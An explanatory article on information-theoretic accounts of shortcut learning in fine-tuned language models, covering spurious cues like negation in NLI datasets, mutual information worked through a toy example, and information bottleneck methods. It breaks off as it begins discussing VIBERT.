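# Information-theoretic accounts of shortcut learning in supervised language models

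## What is a shortcut, and what does information theory measure?

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have already labelled. When the examples are texts, the label may apply to a whole passage, such as whether a film review is favourable (text classification), or to particular words, such as whether they name a person (tagging). Most systems for these tasks start from a language model, a neural network that has learned the regularities of a language from a very large body of text. Engineers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the labelled examples. The fine-tuned model often scores well on new texts from the same source and much worse on texts from elsewhere. A frequent cause is shortcut learning, in which the model predicts the label from an easily detected property of the text, such as a word or a name, that happened to occur with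 the label in the training data.

Information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits, including how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers have used it to study how strongly a property of a text is associated with its label, how much of the text a model retains, and whether models that retain less take fewer shortcuts.

### Negation words and familiar names

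In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, were made. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and enough workers did it that the word became associated with the contradiction label. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

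*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives the counts for MultiNLI. A third of all training pairs are contradictions, but the share rises to 76% among pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation. Some phrases predict the label even more strongly. Every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled "contradiction", according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025).

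A negation word is a surface cue, an easily read property of the text that may correlate with the label. The content feature here is the relation in meaning between the two sentences, which the designers wanted to test. Negation affects meaning, but "not" in a hypothesis does not by itself make a contradiction. The strength of the link between negation and the label in these datasets owes much to the habits of crowd workers, which other writers may not share. A cue like this, whose link with the label holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, is called a spurious cue.

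Named entity recognition is the task of finding and labelling the words in a sentence that name a person, a place, an organisation and so on. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, give the example of a training sentence in which Putin concludes two days of talks and a test sentence in which Putin will face re-election. A tagger could infer from the second sentence that whoever faces re-election is a person, or it could ignore the context and reuse the label that "Putin" had in training. In ACE2005, a standard dataset, 58.4% of the names and other mentions in the test set also appear in the training set, so the second method works for many of them. It fails on names that were not in the training set, and on familiar names in a new role, such as "Washington" for the city after training sentences about the president.

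The problem persists, though it may depend on the kind of model. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for classical Sanskrit, reports large performance gaps between familiar and new names for fine-tuned taggers and smaller ones for Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, conclude that large language models do not tag by recalling memorised pairs of names and labels. One of their tests replaced label words such as "person" with arbitrary symbols. This rules out rote recall of the label words, but the names remain, so a model that knows Putin is a person can still use that knowledge.

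### A cue in the data and a rule in the model

A shortcut is usually defined, following *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. The paper's example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network classifies new pictures with the same layout very well, but does no better than guessing when position no longer predicts shape, because it learned the positions instead of the shapes.

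Geirhos and colleagues sort rules into nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data. Only some of those also fit new test data from the same distribution, meaning data generated and sampled by the same process; the rest have overfitted. Only some of the rules that pass this ordinary test also work on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different distribution. Shortcuts pass the ordinary test but fail the OOD one. "Classify by position" and "classify by shape" fit the training pictures equally well, so testing on more such pictures cannot distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that the network cannot infer from those pictures which rule its designers intended.

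In a text model, a shortcut is the model's reliance on a spurious cue. Finding such a cue in the data does not establish that a given model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested the two separately. They looked for surface patterns associated with a label in MultiNLI, then had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. If a classifier's probability for the associated label dropped, they counted the classifier as relying on the pattern. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 percentage points on average. Both classifiers they tested, fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa, met the criterion for relying on negation words in all three training runs.

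Three other patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT's predictions but had little effect on RoBERTa's, although both models were trained on the same data. One of them, in which one sentence has a word like "always" and the other a word like "never", multiplies the odds of contradiction by 8, compared with 2.9 for plain negation words. So a stronger cue in the data can matter less to a model than a weaker one. Ravuru and Srivastava also report that neither model verifiably used a narrower version of this pattern, which has an odds ratio of 10. This is less convincing evidence than the contrast between BERT and RoBERTa, because removing the narrower pattern still lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, well past their 3-point threshold. The pattern presumably failed on statistical significance, and it occurs in only 1% of contradictions. The contrast between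 the models also has a limitation, which Ravuru and Srivastava concede: rewriting a sentence to remove a pattern cannot hold everything else in it fixed.

### Memorised examples

Networks also memorise single training examples, and this is a different thing from learning a cue. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, call the learning of shortcuts "heuristic memorization" and set it apart from "example-level memorization", as when a network fits a mislabelled example that no general rule would get right. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives the second idea a formal definition. Take a learning algorithm A, a training set S, and the example i in it, with text xᵢ and label yᵢ. Then

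mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[model trained on S without example i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose a sarcastic review gets its correct label in 95% of training runs that include it and in 20% of runs that leave it out. Its score is the difference, 0.75, and Feldman would treat any score above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, as memorised. A review full of words like "dreadful" would score near zero, because the model can learn to label it correctly from other reviews.

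Evidence from film reviews suggests that memorised examples are often those with misleading cues. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ranked training sentences by an approximation of this kind of score. Positive phrases made up 35.8% of the phrases in the most memorised tenth of negative sentences, compared with 23.2% in negative sentences overall. One would expect this if the network classified most sentences by their wording and memorised the exceptions individually.

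A name that occurs in a hundred training sentences is a cue like any other. If it occurs in only one, the tagger's answer for it may depend on that sentence, and learning the cue becomes hard to distinguish from memorising the example.

### The quantities, on a small example

A toy version of natural language inference illustrates the information measures. The label Y is either "contradiction" or "not contradiction", each with probability 0.5. The cue C is whether the hypothesis contains a negation, and it matches the label with probability 0.9. The content feature F is what a careful reader would conclude from both sentences. It matches the label with probability 0.95, since careful readers and annotators sometimes disagree. C and F are independent given Y, so for a pair with a known label, learning that the cue is misleading does not change the probability that the reader errs.

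**Entropy** is the uncertainty about a variable before one sees it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, three equally common labels have 1.58 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Conditional entropy, H(Y|C), is the average uncertainty that remains once C is known. In the toy example, either value of C leaves a 90:10 split between the labels, so

H(Y|C) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

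**Mutual information** is the difference, the number of bits that knowing C removes from the uncertainty about Y:

I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

For the content feature, the remaining uncertainty is 0.286 bits, so I(F;Y) = 0.714 bits. Raising reliability from 90% to 95% increases the information by about a third.

Mutual information is an average over all texts, so a rare cue can have low mutual information with the label even if it is highly informative where it appears. LaBonte and colleagues' counts for MultiNLI show this. A negation in the hypothesis cuts the uncertainty about the label from 1.58 bits to 1.03, but only 7% of hypotheses contain one. The mutual information between negation and label over the whole training set is therefore only about 0.04 bits, yet BERT and RoBERTa both rely on negation.

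**Conditional mutual information** measures what one variable adds for someone who already knows another:

I(C;Y|F) = H(Y|F) − H(Y|C,F) = 0.286 − 0.171 = 0.115 bits

A model that reads F perfectly can therefore still predict the training labels a little better by also using C. Conditioning can also remove a dependence. C and F share 0.416 bits because both depend on the label, but once the label is known, neither helps predict the other, so I(C;F|Y) is zero.

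The remaining two quantities compare a true distribution p with a model's estimate q. The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is the average cost in bits of believing q when p is true:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

It is zero only when the two agree, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the actual joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. **Cross-entropy** adds the cost of the wrong belief to the uncertainty that was there anyway:

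H(p,q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Most classifiers are trained to minimise this loss. A model given only C minimises it by assigning 90% probability to the label C indicates. Its average loss is then 0.469 bits, which equals H(Y|C). Each bit of information about the label that a model uses reduces its average training loss by one bit, whether that information comes from C or F.

If the test data come from writers with other habits, so that C matches the label only half the time, C is independent of Y and I(C;Y) falls to zero. The accuracy of a model that uses C alone drops from 90% to 50%. The model still assigns 90% probability to the label C indicates, so its loss is 0.152 bits when that label is right and 3.322 bits when it is wrong. The average is 1.737 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit for a model that ignores the text and gives each label 50%. The extra 0.737 bits is the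 KL divergence between the even odds that now hold and the 90:10 odds the model learned.

| The model sees | Information about Y, training | Accuracy, training | Loss, training | Information about Y, test | Accuracy, test | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.531 bits | 90% | 0.469 bits | 0 bits | 50% | 1.737 bits |
| F only | 0.714 bits | 95% | 0.286 bits | 0.714 bits | 95% | 0.286 bits |

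The training columns would look the same if F had failed on the test data instead of C. Nobody could have computed from the training distribution that C would fail; that was an assumption about the other writers.

A result similar to the toy one occurs in practice with another surface cue, word overlap between premise and hypothesis. HANS is a test set in which the overlap is always high but only half the pairs are entailments, so the cue carries no information about the label. It includes pairs such as "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 MultiNLI examples per label and tested it on HANS. The model classified 98.7% of the entailments correctly and 7.4% of the other pairs, or about 53% overall.

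## What is superfluous information, and do shortcuts count as part of it?

A text model turns its input X into an internal vector, the representation Z, and predicts the label Y from that vector. Z usually retains more about the text than the prediction needs, such as how long the hypothesis is or which city it mentions. I(X;Z|Y) measures this surplus, which is the information Z still gives about the text once the label is known. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) call it superfluous information in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*. One proposed way to prevent models from relying on shortcuts is to train them to discard superfluous information, which can work only if the shortcuts are part of it.

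The definition comes from the chain rule of mutual information, which splits what two variables jointly reveal about a third into what one reveals and what the other adds. For X and Y, the split can run in either order:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

The last term is zero if Z depends on Y only through X, meaning that the model computes Z from the text without seeing the label. Equating the two right-hand sides then gives

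I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

Everything Z retains about the text is therefore either predictive information, I(Y;Z), or superfluous information. The assumption is mild. Random noise in the computation of Z does not violate it, provided the noise is independent of the label. Memorisation does not violate it either, because even a network that has stored a training sentence's label in its weights computes Z from the sentence alone once those weights are fixed.

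In the toy example, the negation cue C matches the label 90% of the time, and F, the careful reader's verdict, matches it 95% of the time. If Z consists of C alone, I(X;Z) is 1 bit, because the text determines C and both values of C are equally common. Of this, 0.531 bits are predictive and 0.469 are superfluous. If Z consists of F alone, 0.714 bits are predictive and 0.286 are superfluous.

To someone who already knows the label, the superfluous information in C shows only whether this pair is an exception to the crowd workers' habit, and the superfluous information in F shows only whether the reader disagreed with the annotator. For balanced yes-or-no features like these, the amount of superfluous information depends only on how often the feature and the label disagree, whatever the reason. If the task were harder and the reader matched the label only 75% of the time, F would have 0.189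 predictive bits and 0.811 superfluous bits. The content feature would then have more superfluous information than the cue, so a procedure that kept the feature with less of it would keep the negation word.

### Using a second view to decide what to discard

Federici and colleagues wanted to remove superfluous information without using labels, and they prove that this requires some assumption about the task. If one representation retains less information about the input than another, it is always possible to construct a label that the richer representation can at least partly predict and the poorer one cannot predict at all. Information is therefore superfluous only relative to a given task.

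Their assumption is that each item comes in two views, such as two photographs of the same object from different angles. View V₁ is redundant with respect to V₂ if it adds nothing about the label once V₂ is known, that is, if I(Y;V₁|V₂) = 0. When this holds in both directions, the second view can stand in for the missing label:

I(V₁;Z₁) = I(V₂;Z₁) + I(V₁;Z₁|V₂)

Here Z₁ is the representation of V₁. The last term measures the information Z₁ retains that the other view lacks. This information cannot help predict the label, so the model can safely drop it. Federici and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using slightly shifted and corrupted copies of an image as the two views. The resulting representation contained almost nothing but label information, and a classifier built on it lost hardly any accuracy when trained with only one labelled example per digit.

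That experiment worked because small shifts don't change which digit an image shows. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) argues more generally that the choice of views controls what a representation captures, and that the best choice depends on the task. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that a model trained this way loses any useful information the views do not share. Federici and colleagues probably encountered this problem with photographs and their user-supplied tags. Stronger compression greatly improved accuracy when labels were scarce but slightly reduced it when all the labels were available, and they suspect that the photographs and tags were not fully redundant.

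For a spurious cue, though, the aim is to lose information. Suppose the second view of a sentence pair is a rewritten version with the same meaning, in which negations are added or removed at random. The views then share F but not C, so all of C counts as superfluous. The method assumes that the views are mutually redundant, and it removes the cue only because this assumption fails on the training distribution. The original contains 0.115 bits about the label that the rewriting destroyed, which is exactly the information C adds to F.

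If the second view were instead another hypothesis with the same label, written by the same crowd for a different premise, the two negation cues would agree 82% of the time and share 0.320 bits. A model trained to keep shared information would then retain the cue. The choice of views therefore determines whether negation counts as superfluous. *MINER* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicitly for named entity recognition. Its second view is the same sentence with a different name of the same type, so that the model learns to drop information specific to the name. *MINER* adds this view partly because the usual compression objective does not identify which features will generalise.

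### Irrelevant details, redundant cues and cues that add information

It helps to separate surface properties by their relation to the label. Some are simply irrelevant. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as something that affects the input but is independent of the label, so that I(Y;N) = 0. A city's name would qualify if it were equally common under every label. They consider representations that are sufficient, meaning that they lose no information about the label, and prove that for any such Z

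I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)

By the decomposition above, the right-hand side is the superfluous information in Z, so reducing it limits how much information Z can retain about any nuisance.

Negation predicts the label, so it is not a nuisance in this sense. Achille and Soatto write that invariance to nuisances keeps a classifier from overfitting to spurious correlations in the training set, but under their definition these correlations can only be coincidences in a finite sample, which would disappear with more data. The link between negation and contradiction would remain even with a million more sentence pairs from the same crowd workers.

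Other surface properties predict the label but add nothing once the content is known. In the toy example, this would happen if F always matched the label. C would still have 0.531 bits of predictive information on its own, but I(C;Y|F) would be zero, so a model that kept F could drop C without losing any information about the label. When F matches the label 95% of the time, dropping C loses 0.115 bits. Only irrelevant details are plainly superfluous. A redundant cue is dispensable if the model has something better, and a cue that adds information is useful on the training distribution.

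*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between content features that are fully informative about the label and those that are only partially informative. Its example is a dataset of coloured handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training. In one version, the digit contains all the information the image holds about the label. In another, some labels are corrupt, and the colour holds information about them that the digit lacks. Ahuja and colleagues believe that content features are fully informative in most human-labelled datasets, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background.

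This assumption seems less safe for SNLI, because crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. If a hypothesis is ambiguous, a "not" in it is some evidence of the label the worker was given, so the cue adds information even for a reader who understands the text perfectly.

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, split the information that a cue C and a content feature F carry about the label Y into a part unique to each, a redundant part, and a synergistic part that only the two together provide. They propose the cue's unique part as a measure of how spurious a dataset is. To compute it, they take the smallest value of I(Y;C|F) over all joint distributions that preserve each feature's separate relation to the label.

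In the toy example with F at 95%, C has no unique information about the label, because flipping F at random one time in eighteen produces a feature that matches the label as often as C does. The 0.115 bits that C adds are all synergistic. With F at 75%, C's unique information is 0.342 bits. The measure therefore detects a cue that is more accurate than the content feature, but it can miss a less accurate cue that still adds information.

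Halder and colleagues tested the measure on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. They estimated that 0.167 bits of information were unique to the background and practically none to the bird. A network trained on these photographs was right 30% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. After they balanced the combinations, the background's unique information fell almost to zero and accuracy on the worst combination rose to 87%.

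The association is striking, but the estimate cannot be literally correct. The kind of bird determines the label in this dataset, so the background cannot contain any information about the label that the bird lacks. Halder and colleagues first assigned each background and each bird to a cluster, and the bird clusters evidently lost most of what distinguishes the two kinds. Their estimate reflects what was easy to extract from the images, which may be why it tracks the network's behaviour. They also acknowledge that someone must first decide which features are spurious.

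### Robust features under an ideal distribution

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) starts from the minimal sufficient statistic. A summary S of the text X is sufficient if it keeps all the information X has about the label Y, so that I(S;Y) = I(X;Y) (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019, *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*). It is minimal if it also retains as little information about X as any sufficient summary can. Such a summary sorts the texts into as few groups as possible without losing information about the label, so two texts belong in the same group exactly when they have the same label probabilities.

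In the toy example with F at 95%, suppose only C and F matter for the label. Their four combinations give different probabilities of contradiction: 99.4% if both features point to it, 67.9% if only F does, 32.1% if only C does, and 0.6% if neither does. A sufficient representation must therefore distinguish all four combinations, so the minimal one contains both C and F. It has 0.829 predictive bits and 0.755 superfluous bits. No sufficient representation has fewer superfluous bits, so the cue remains even after removing everything that sufficiency allows.

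Zhou and colleagues therefore define robust features on a different distribution. They imagine an ideal one that combines every value of the spurious variables with every label in equal proportions, so that cows appear in deserts as often as on grass. The robust features T are the minimal sufficient statistic under this distribution. Another representation T′ contains spurious features if

H_ideal(T′|T) > 0

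The condition means that knowing the robust features leaves some uncertainty about T′. Negation meets it because sentences with the same meaning can differ in whether they use negation, as "Don't worry" and "Be calm" do. The number of words in the hypothesis also meets it, even if that number is unrelated to the label, so the definition covers harmless details as well as shortcuts.

Under the ideal distribution, C matches the label half the time while F still matches it 95% of the time. The split changes as follows, in bits:

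| Z contains | Predictive, training | Superfluous, training | Predictive, ideal | Superfluous, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 1 |
| F only | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| C and F | 0.829 | 0.755 | 0.714 | 1.286 |

Under the ideal distribution, adding C to F contributes one bit of superfluous information and no predictive information. Under the training distribution, it also contributes 0.115 bits of predictive information. Whether a shortcut counts as superfluous therefore depends on the distribution used in the calculation, and a model is trained only on the one where the cue is predictive.

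### The theorem on covariate shift

Zhou and colleagues then ask when the minimal sufficient statistic of the training data, T_train, would be free of spurious features. They consider covariate shift, in which some texts are more or less common in training than under the ideal distribution, but each text has the same label probabilities in both. Their Theorem 1 states that in this case

H_train(T_train|T_ideal) = 0

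On the training distribution, the robust features therefore determine T_train. They determine each text's label probabilities under the ideal distribution, and these probabilities are the same in training, so the robust features are sufficient for the training data too. T_train is a minimal sufficient statistic for that data, which makes it a function of every sufficient one, including the robust features. By Corollary 1, if every text possible under the ideal distribution can also occur in training, T_train is minimal and sufficient under the ideal distribution as well.

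Without that extra condition, the theorem does little to rule out shortcuts, because its entropy is computed on the training distribution. Suppose every contradiction in the training data contains a negation and no other pair does. C and F are identical on these data, so each is a minimal sufficient statistic and satisfies the theorem. Under the ideal distribution, F leaves one bit of uncertainty about C, so a model that learned C has learned a purely spurious feature.

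No information measure on the training data favours F over C here. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), which analyses shortcuts in the reasoning of language models, breaks such ties by assuming that the shortcut takes much less effort to learn. Researchers also can't use the training data to detect whether the model relies on the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava screen for reliance on a cue by checking how often a classifier predicts the associated label on training examples where that label is wrong, but here there are none.

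Zhou and colleagues created this situation artificially. They trained a small recurrent network to read a string of letters and numbers and compute a digit from the numbers by a fixed arithmetic rule. In one version, every training string also contained a special letter sequence marking the part of the string that gave the answer by itself. The network scored 100% on new strings with the marker and 10.3% on strings without it, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

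In another version, the numbers in the last part of each training string always followed the same pattern, so the network never saw a case where that part should contribute nothing. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 14.7% when such cases appeared. The network had failed to learn part of the rule, rather than picking up an extra cue. Both problems can occur when the training data cover only some of the possible inputs.

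In theory, rare exceptions would prevent the first failure. If one contradiction in a million lacked a negation, C would no longer be sufficient. But Corollary 1 is about minimal sufficient statistics of a known distribution, and training on a finite sample need not find such a statistic. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) acknowledges that networks with too many parameters or too little regularisation may not find one.

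Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that the problem can arise even without excess parameters. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the label itself. Another, ten times as large, was a cue that matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were random noise. Every combination of cue and label could occur, and the input always determined the label, so the conditions of Corollary 1 held. The model still relied on the cue and used the noise to fit the exceptions. It classified all the training examples correctly, but fewer than 40% of the examples in a test set where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

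Real datasets contain exceptions too. In MultiNLI, about a quarter of the pairs with a negation are not contradictions. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI in the ordinary way, it reached 86.2% accuracy overall but 70.8% on the worst of nine groups defined by label and type of negation. Giving more weight in training to groups where the model did poorly raised accuracy on the worst group to about 78%, so the proportions in the training data explain at least part of the gap, though some groups may also be harder.

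### How much the ideal distribution assumes

The covariate shift assumption is restrictive. Going from the training distribution to the ideal one changes how often each cue occurs with each label, which generally changes the label probabilities of individual texts unless every text has only one possible label. In the toy example, a pair in which C and F both point to contradiction has a 99.4% chance of being a contradiction in training and a 95% chance under the ideal distribution. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply, and T_train, which contains both C and F, includes the cue even though no combination of cue and label is missing. In effect, the theorem covers only redundant cues, not those that add information. Corollary 1 has the further problem that no collection of sentence pairs comes close to covering every possible text.

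The ideal distribution also requires a complete list of the spurious variables, including ones nobody has observed, and that list determines which features count as robust. If someone listed F instead of C, the same construction would make F independent of the label and leave C, the negation word, with its 0.531 bits, so C would count as the robust feature. That choice is mathematically valid, but people reject it because they know what the task is meant to test.

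Even with an agreed list, equal label proportions may be impossible or undesirable. A hypothesis that repeats its premise word for word always follows from it, so the labels can't be equally common among such hypotheses. Negation may also be somewhat more common in contradictions no matter who writes them, and the ideal distribution would remove that part of the association along with the part that comes from crowd workers' habits.

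A less demanding approach compares the training data with the data a model will face in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the target beyond the core feature in training but adds none in deployment. The toy cue qualifies because it adds nothing among writers with other habits. This definition doesn't require a list of every conceivable confounder, but it does require labelled data from deployment or other knowledge of how the labels behave there. It excludes the cue in Puli and colleagues' experiment, which added no information even in training, although their model relied on it and failed when it changed.

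## Does compressing the representation remove surface cues?

Engineers can make a model pay for superfluous information by adding a charge to its training objective. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the standard version, the information bottleneck (IB), in 1999. Training looks for a representation Z of the text X that minimises

−I(Z;Y) + β I(Z;X)

The first term adds 1 to the objective for each bit of information Z holds about the label Y, and the second subtracts β for each bit Z holds about the text. There is no penalty for retaining the whole text when β is zero. When β is above 1, the best representation is empty, because Z never holds more information about the label than about the text.

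Some papers multiply the label term by β instead, so a large β means little compression. Others penalize only the superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y), as in the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) compares this method with several relatives. Penalizing only the superfluous information just changes the relative weight of prediction and compression. I(X;Z) is the sum of the predictive and the superfluous information, so for β below 1, penalizing all of it with weight β is equivalent to penalizing the superfluous part alone with weight β/(1−β).

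### Which feature the charge removes

In the toy example, suppose Z can contain the negation cue C, the content feature F, both or neither. The table shows the range of β in which each choice minimises the objective. The last column gives the average loss on text by writers with other habits, for whom C matches the label only half the time but F predicts it as well as before. Information and loss are in bits.

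| F matches the label | Z contains | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | Best choice when β is | Loss if C fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | C and F | 0.829 | 1.584 | below 0.20 | 0.496 |
| 95% | F only | 0.714 | 1 | 0.20 to 0.71 | 0.286 |
| 95% | C only | 0.531 | 1 | never | 1.737 |
| 75% | C and F | 0.601 | 1.881 | below 0.08 | 1.422 |
| 75% | C only | 0.531 | 1 | 0.08 to 0.53 | 1.737 |
| 75% | F only | 0.189 | 1 | never | 0.811 |

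When F matches the label 95% of the time, adding C to F improves prediction by 0.115 bits and requires retaining 0.584 more bits of input, because F already contains the other 0.416 bits of C. That is a gain of about 0.20 bits per bit retained, so it is better to drop C once β exceeds 0.20. Dropping it cuts the loss on the new writers' text from 0.496 to 0.286 bits, as one would hope from compression.

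When F matches the label only 75% of the time, the same penalty can increase the loss on the new text. Adding F to C now improves prediction by 0.070 bits and uses 0.881 more bits of input, a gain of about 0.08 per bit. Above β = 0.08, the representation drops the content feature (F) and keeps the negation word (C), which raises the loss on the new text from 1.422 to 1.737 bits. No value of β makes it keep F alone.

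The bottleneck ranks features by their yield, the bits of information they give about the label per bit of input they keep, and a surface cue can have the higher yield. The network must also be able to compute F. If it only partly works out how two sentences are related, its version of F may be closer to the 75% one, however well a careful reader would do. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with training data from several sources, which can expose an unstable cue because its relationship to the label changes between sources.

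### A loss that a network can minimise

Neither term of the objective can be computed exactly for a real network, because I(Z;Y) depends on the true label probabilities for every possible Z, and I(Z;X) depends on the distribution of Z over all texts. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer et al., 2016) replaces each term with a bound that can be used to train a network.

Their first ingredient is a noisy encoder. For each text x, the network outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every coordinate of the representation, then draws

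z = μ(x) + σ(x) ε

where ε is standard normal noise. Without noise, a single real number could in principle store the whole text in its decimal places, so narrowing the vector would not guarantee any compression. Because ε does not depend on the network's parameters, ordinary gradient training can adjust both μ and σ.

The second ingredient is a classifier q(y|z), which stands in for the true label probabilities given z. Its cross-entropy can't be lower than the true conditional entropy H(Y|Z), since the difference between them is a KL divergence. Therefore

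I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

The data fix H(Y), so raising this lower bound just means reducing the usual classification loss.

The third is a prior r(z), a fixed distribution such as the standard normal. I(Z;X) is the average KL divergence between the code for one text, p(z|x), and the mixture of the codes for all texts, p(z). The mixture is the part that nobody can compute. Putting r(z) in its place gives

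E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))] = I(Z;X) + D(p(z)‖r(z)) ≥ I(Z;X)

so the substitute never understates how much Z retains. With both bounds in place, the loss for training example n is

−log q(yₙ|zₙ) + β D(p(z|xₙ)‖r(z))

For a standard normal prior, each coordinate adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats to the second term, where a nat is 1.44 bits. This amount is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the coordinate is pure noise and does not depend on the text. A coordinate that encodes a yes-or-no cue as +1 or −1 with σ = 0.5 adds 1.18 bits, although such a cue holds at most 1 bit. The excess comes from the mismatch between the prior and the actual mixture of codes.

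Noise also smooths the thresholds in the table. With F at 95% and β = 0.5, the best choice in the table was F alone. If the encoder can add noise, the best code is a single bit that matches F 99.6% of the time when C agrees with F, but only 88% of the time when C disagrees. This code scores better on the IB objective than F does, and the cue still influences it. As β rises, the representation carries less information about both features, until it is empty at about β = 0.86.

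These values of β don't carry over to real networks. On handwritten digits, where the image determines the label, the ideal objective would preserve the digit's identity for any β below 1. Yet Alemi and colleagues found that errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. The bounds, the training procedure and the way a program sums the compression penalty over coordinates can all change the penalty's effective strength.

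Their results do show how little information about an image a classifier needs to retain. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network with β = 0.01 retained about 45 bits per image and classified 80.1% correctly. With β = 0, it retained more than 10,000 bits and classified 78.9% correctly. These bit counts are upper bounds, and estimating I(X;Z) raises further problems. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so accuracy on them can't reveal a shortcut.

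### Codes for parsing

*Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck* (Li and Eisner, 2019) was one of the earlier applications of the information bottleneck to language models, and it examined what compression discards. Li and Eisner started from ELMo, a language model that assigns each word a vector depending on its context. The task was dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence attaches to and the grammatical relation between them. They left ELMo unchanged and trained an encoder and a parser together. The encoder compressed each word's vector into either one of a small set of tags or a noisy vector, and the parser received only the compressed version.

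With 64 tags, the codes retained on average 71% of the information in conventional part-of-speech labels across nine languages, although training never used those labels. The noisy vectors lost much of the information that identifies individual words. With light compression, a classifier predicting a word's stem from its noisy vector was wrong less than 15% of the time. At β = 0.01, it was wrong 66% or 89% of the time in English, depending on which ELMo layer supplied the input. Words such as "player" and "buyer" play similar roles in a sentence, so distinguishing them does little to help parsing.

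Parsing improved as well. Across the nine languages, the parser attached and labelled an average of 80.1% of words correctly with the original vectors and 82.6% with the noisy ones. With vectors that were equally narrow but had no noise, it reached 81.6%, so 1.5 points of the 2.5-point gain came from learning a smaller, task-specific vector and the rest came from the information penalty.

Compression also merged common nouns with proper nouns, which behave alike in grammar, but a name tagger depends on the distinction between them. Li and Eisner's encoder discarded information that parsing didn't need, so their results don't show what a bottleneck does with a cue that predicts the training labels.

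### Small training sets and new datasets

*Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) addresses that question by fine-tuning all of VIBERT, a model with a noisy bottleneck between BERT's sentence vector and the classifier.

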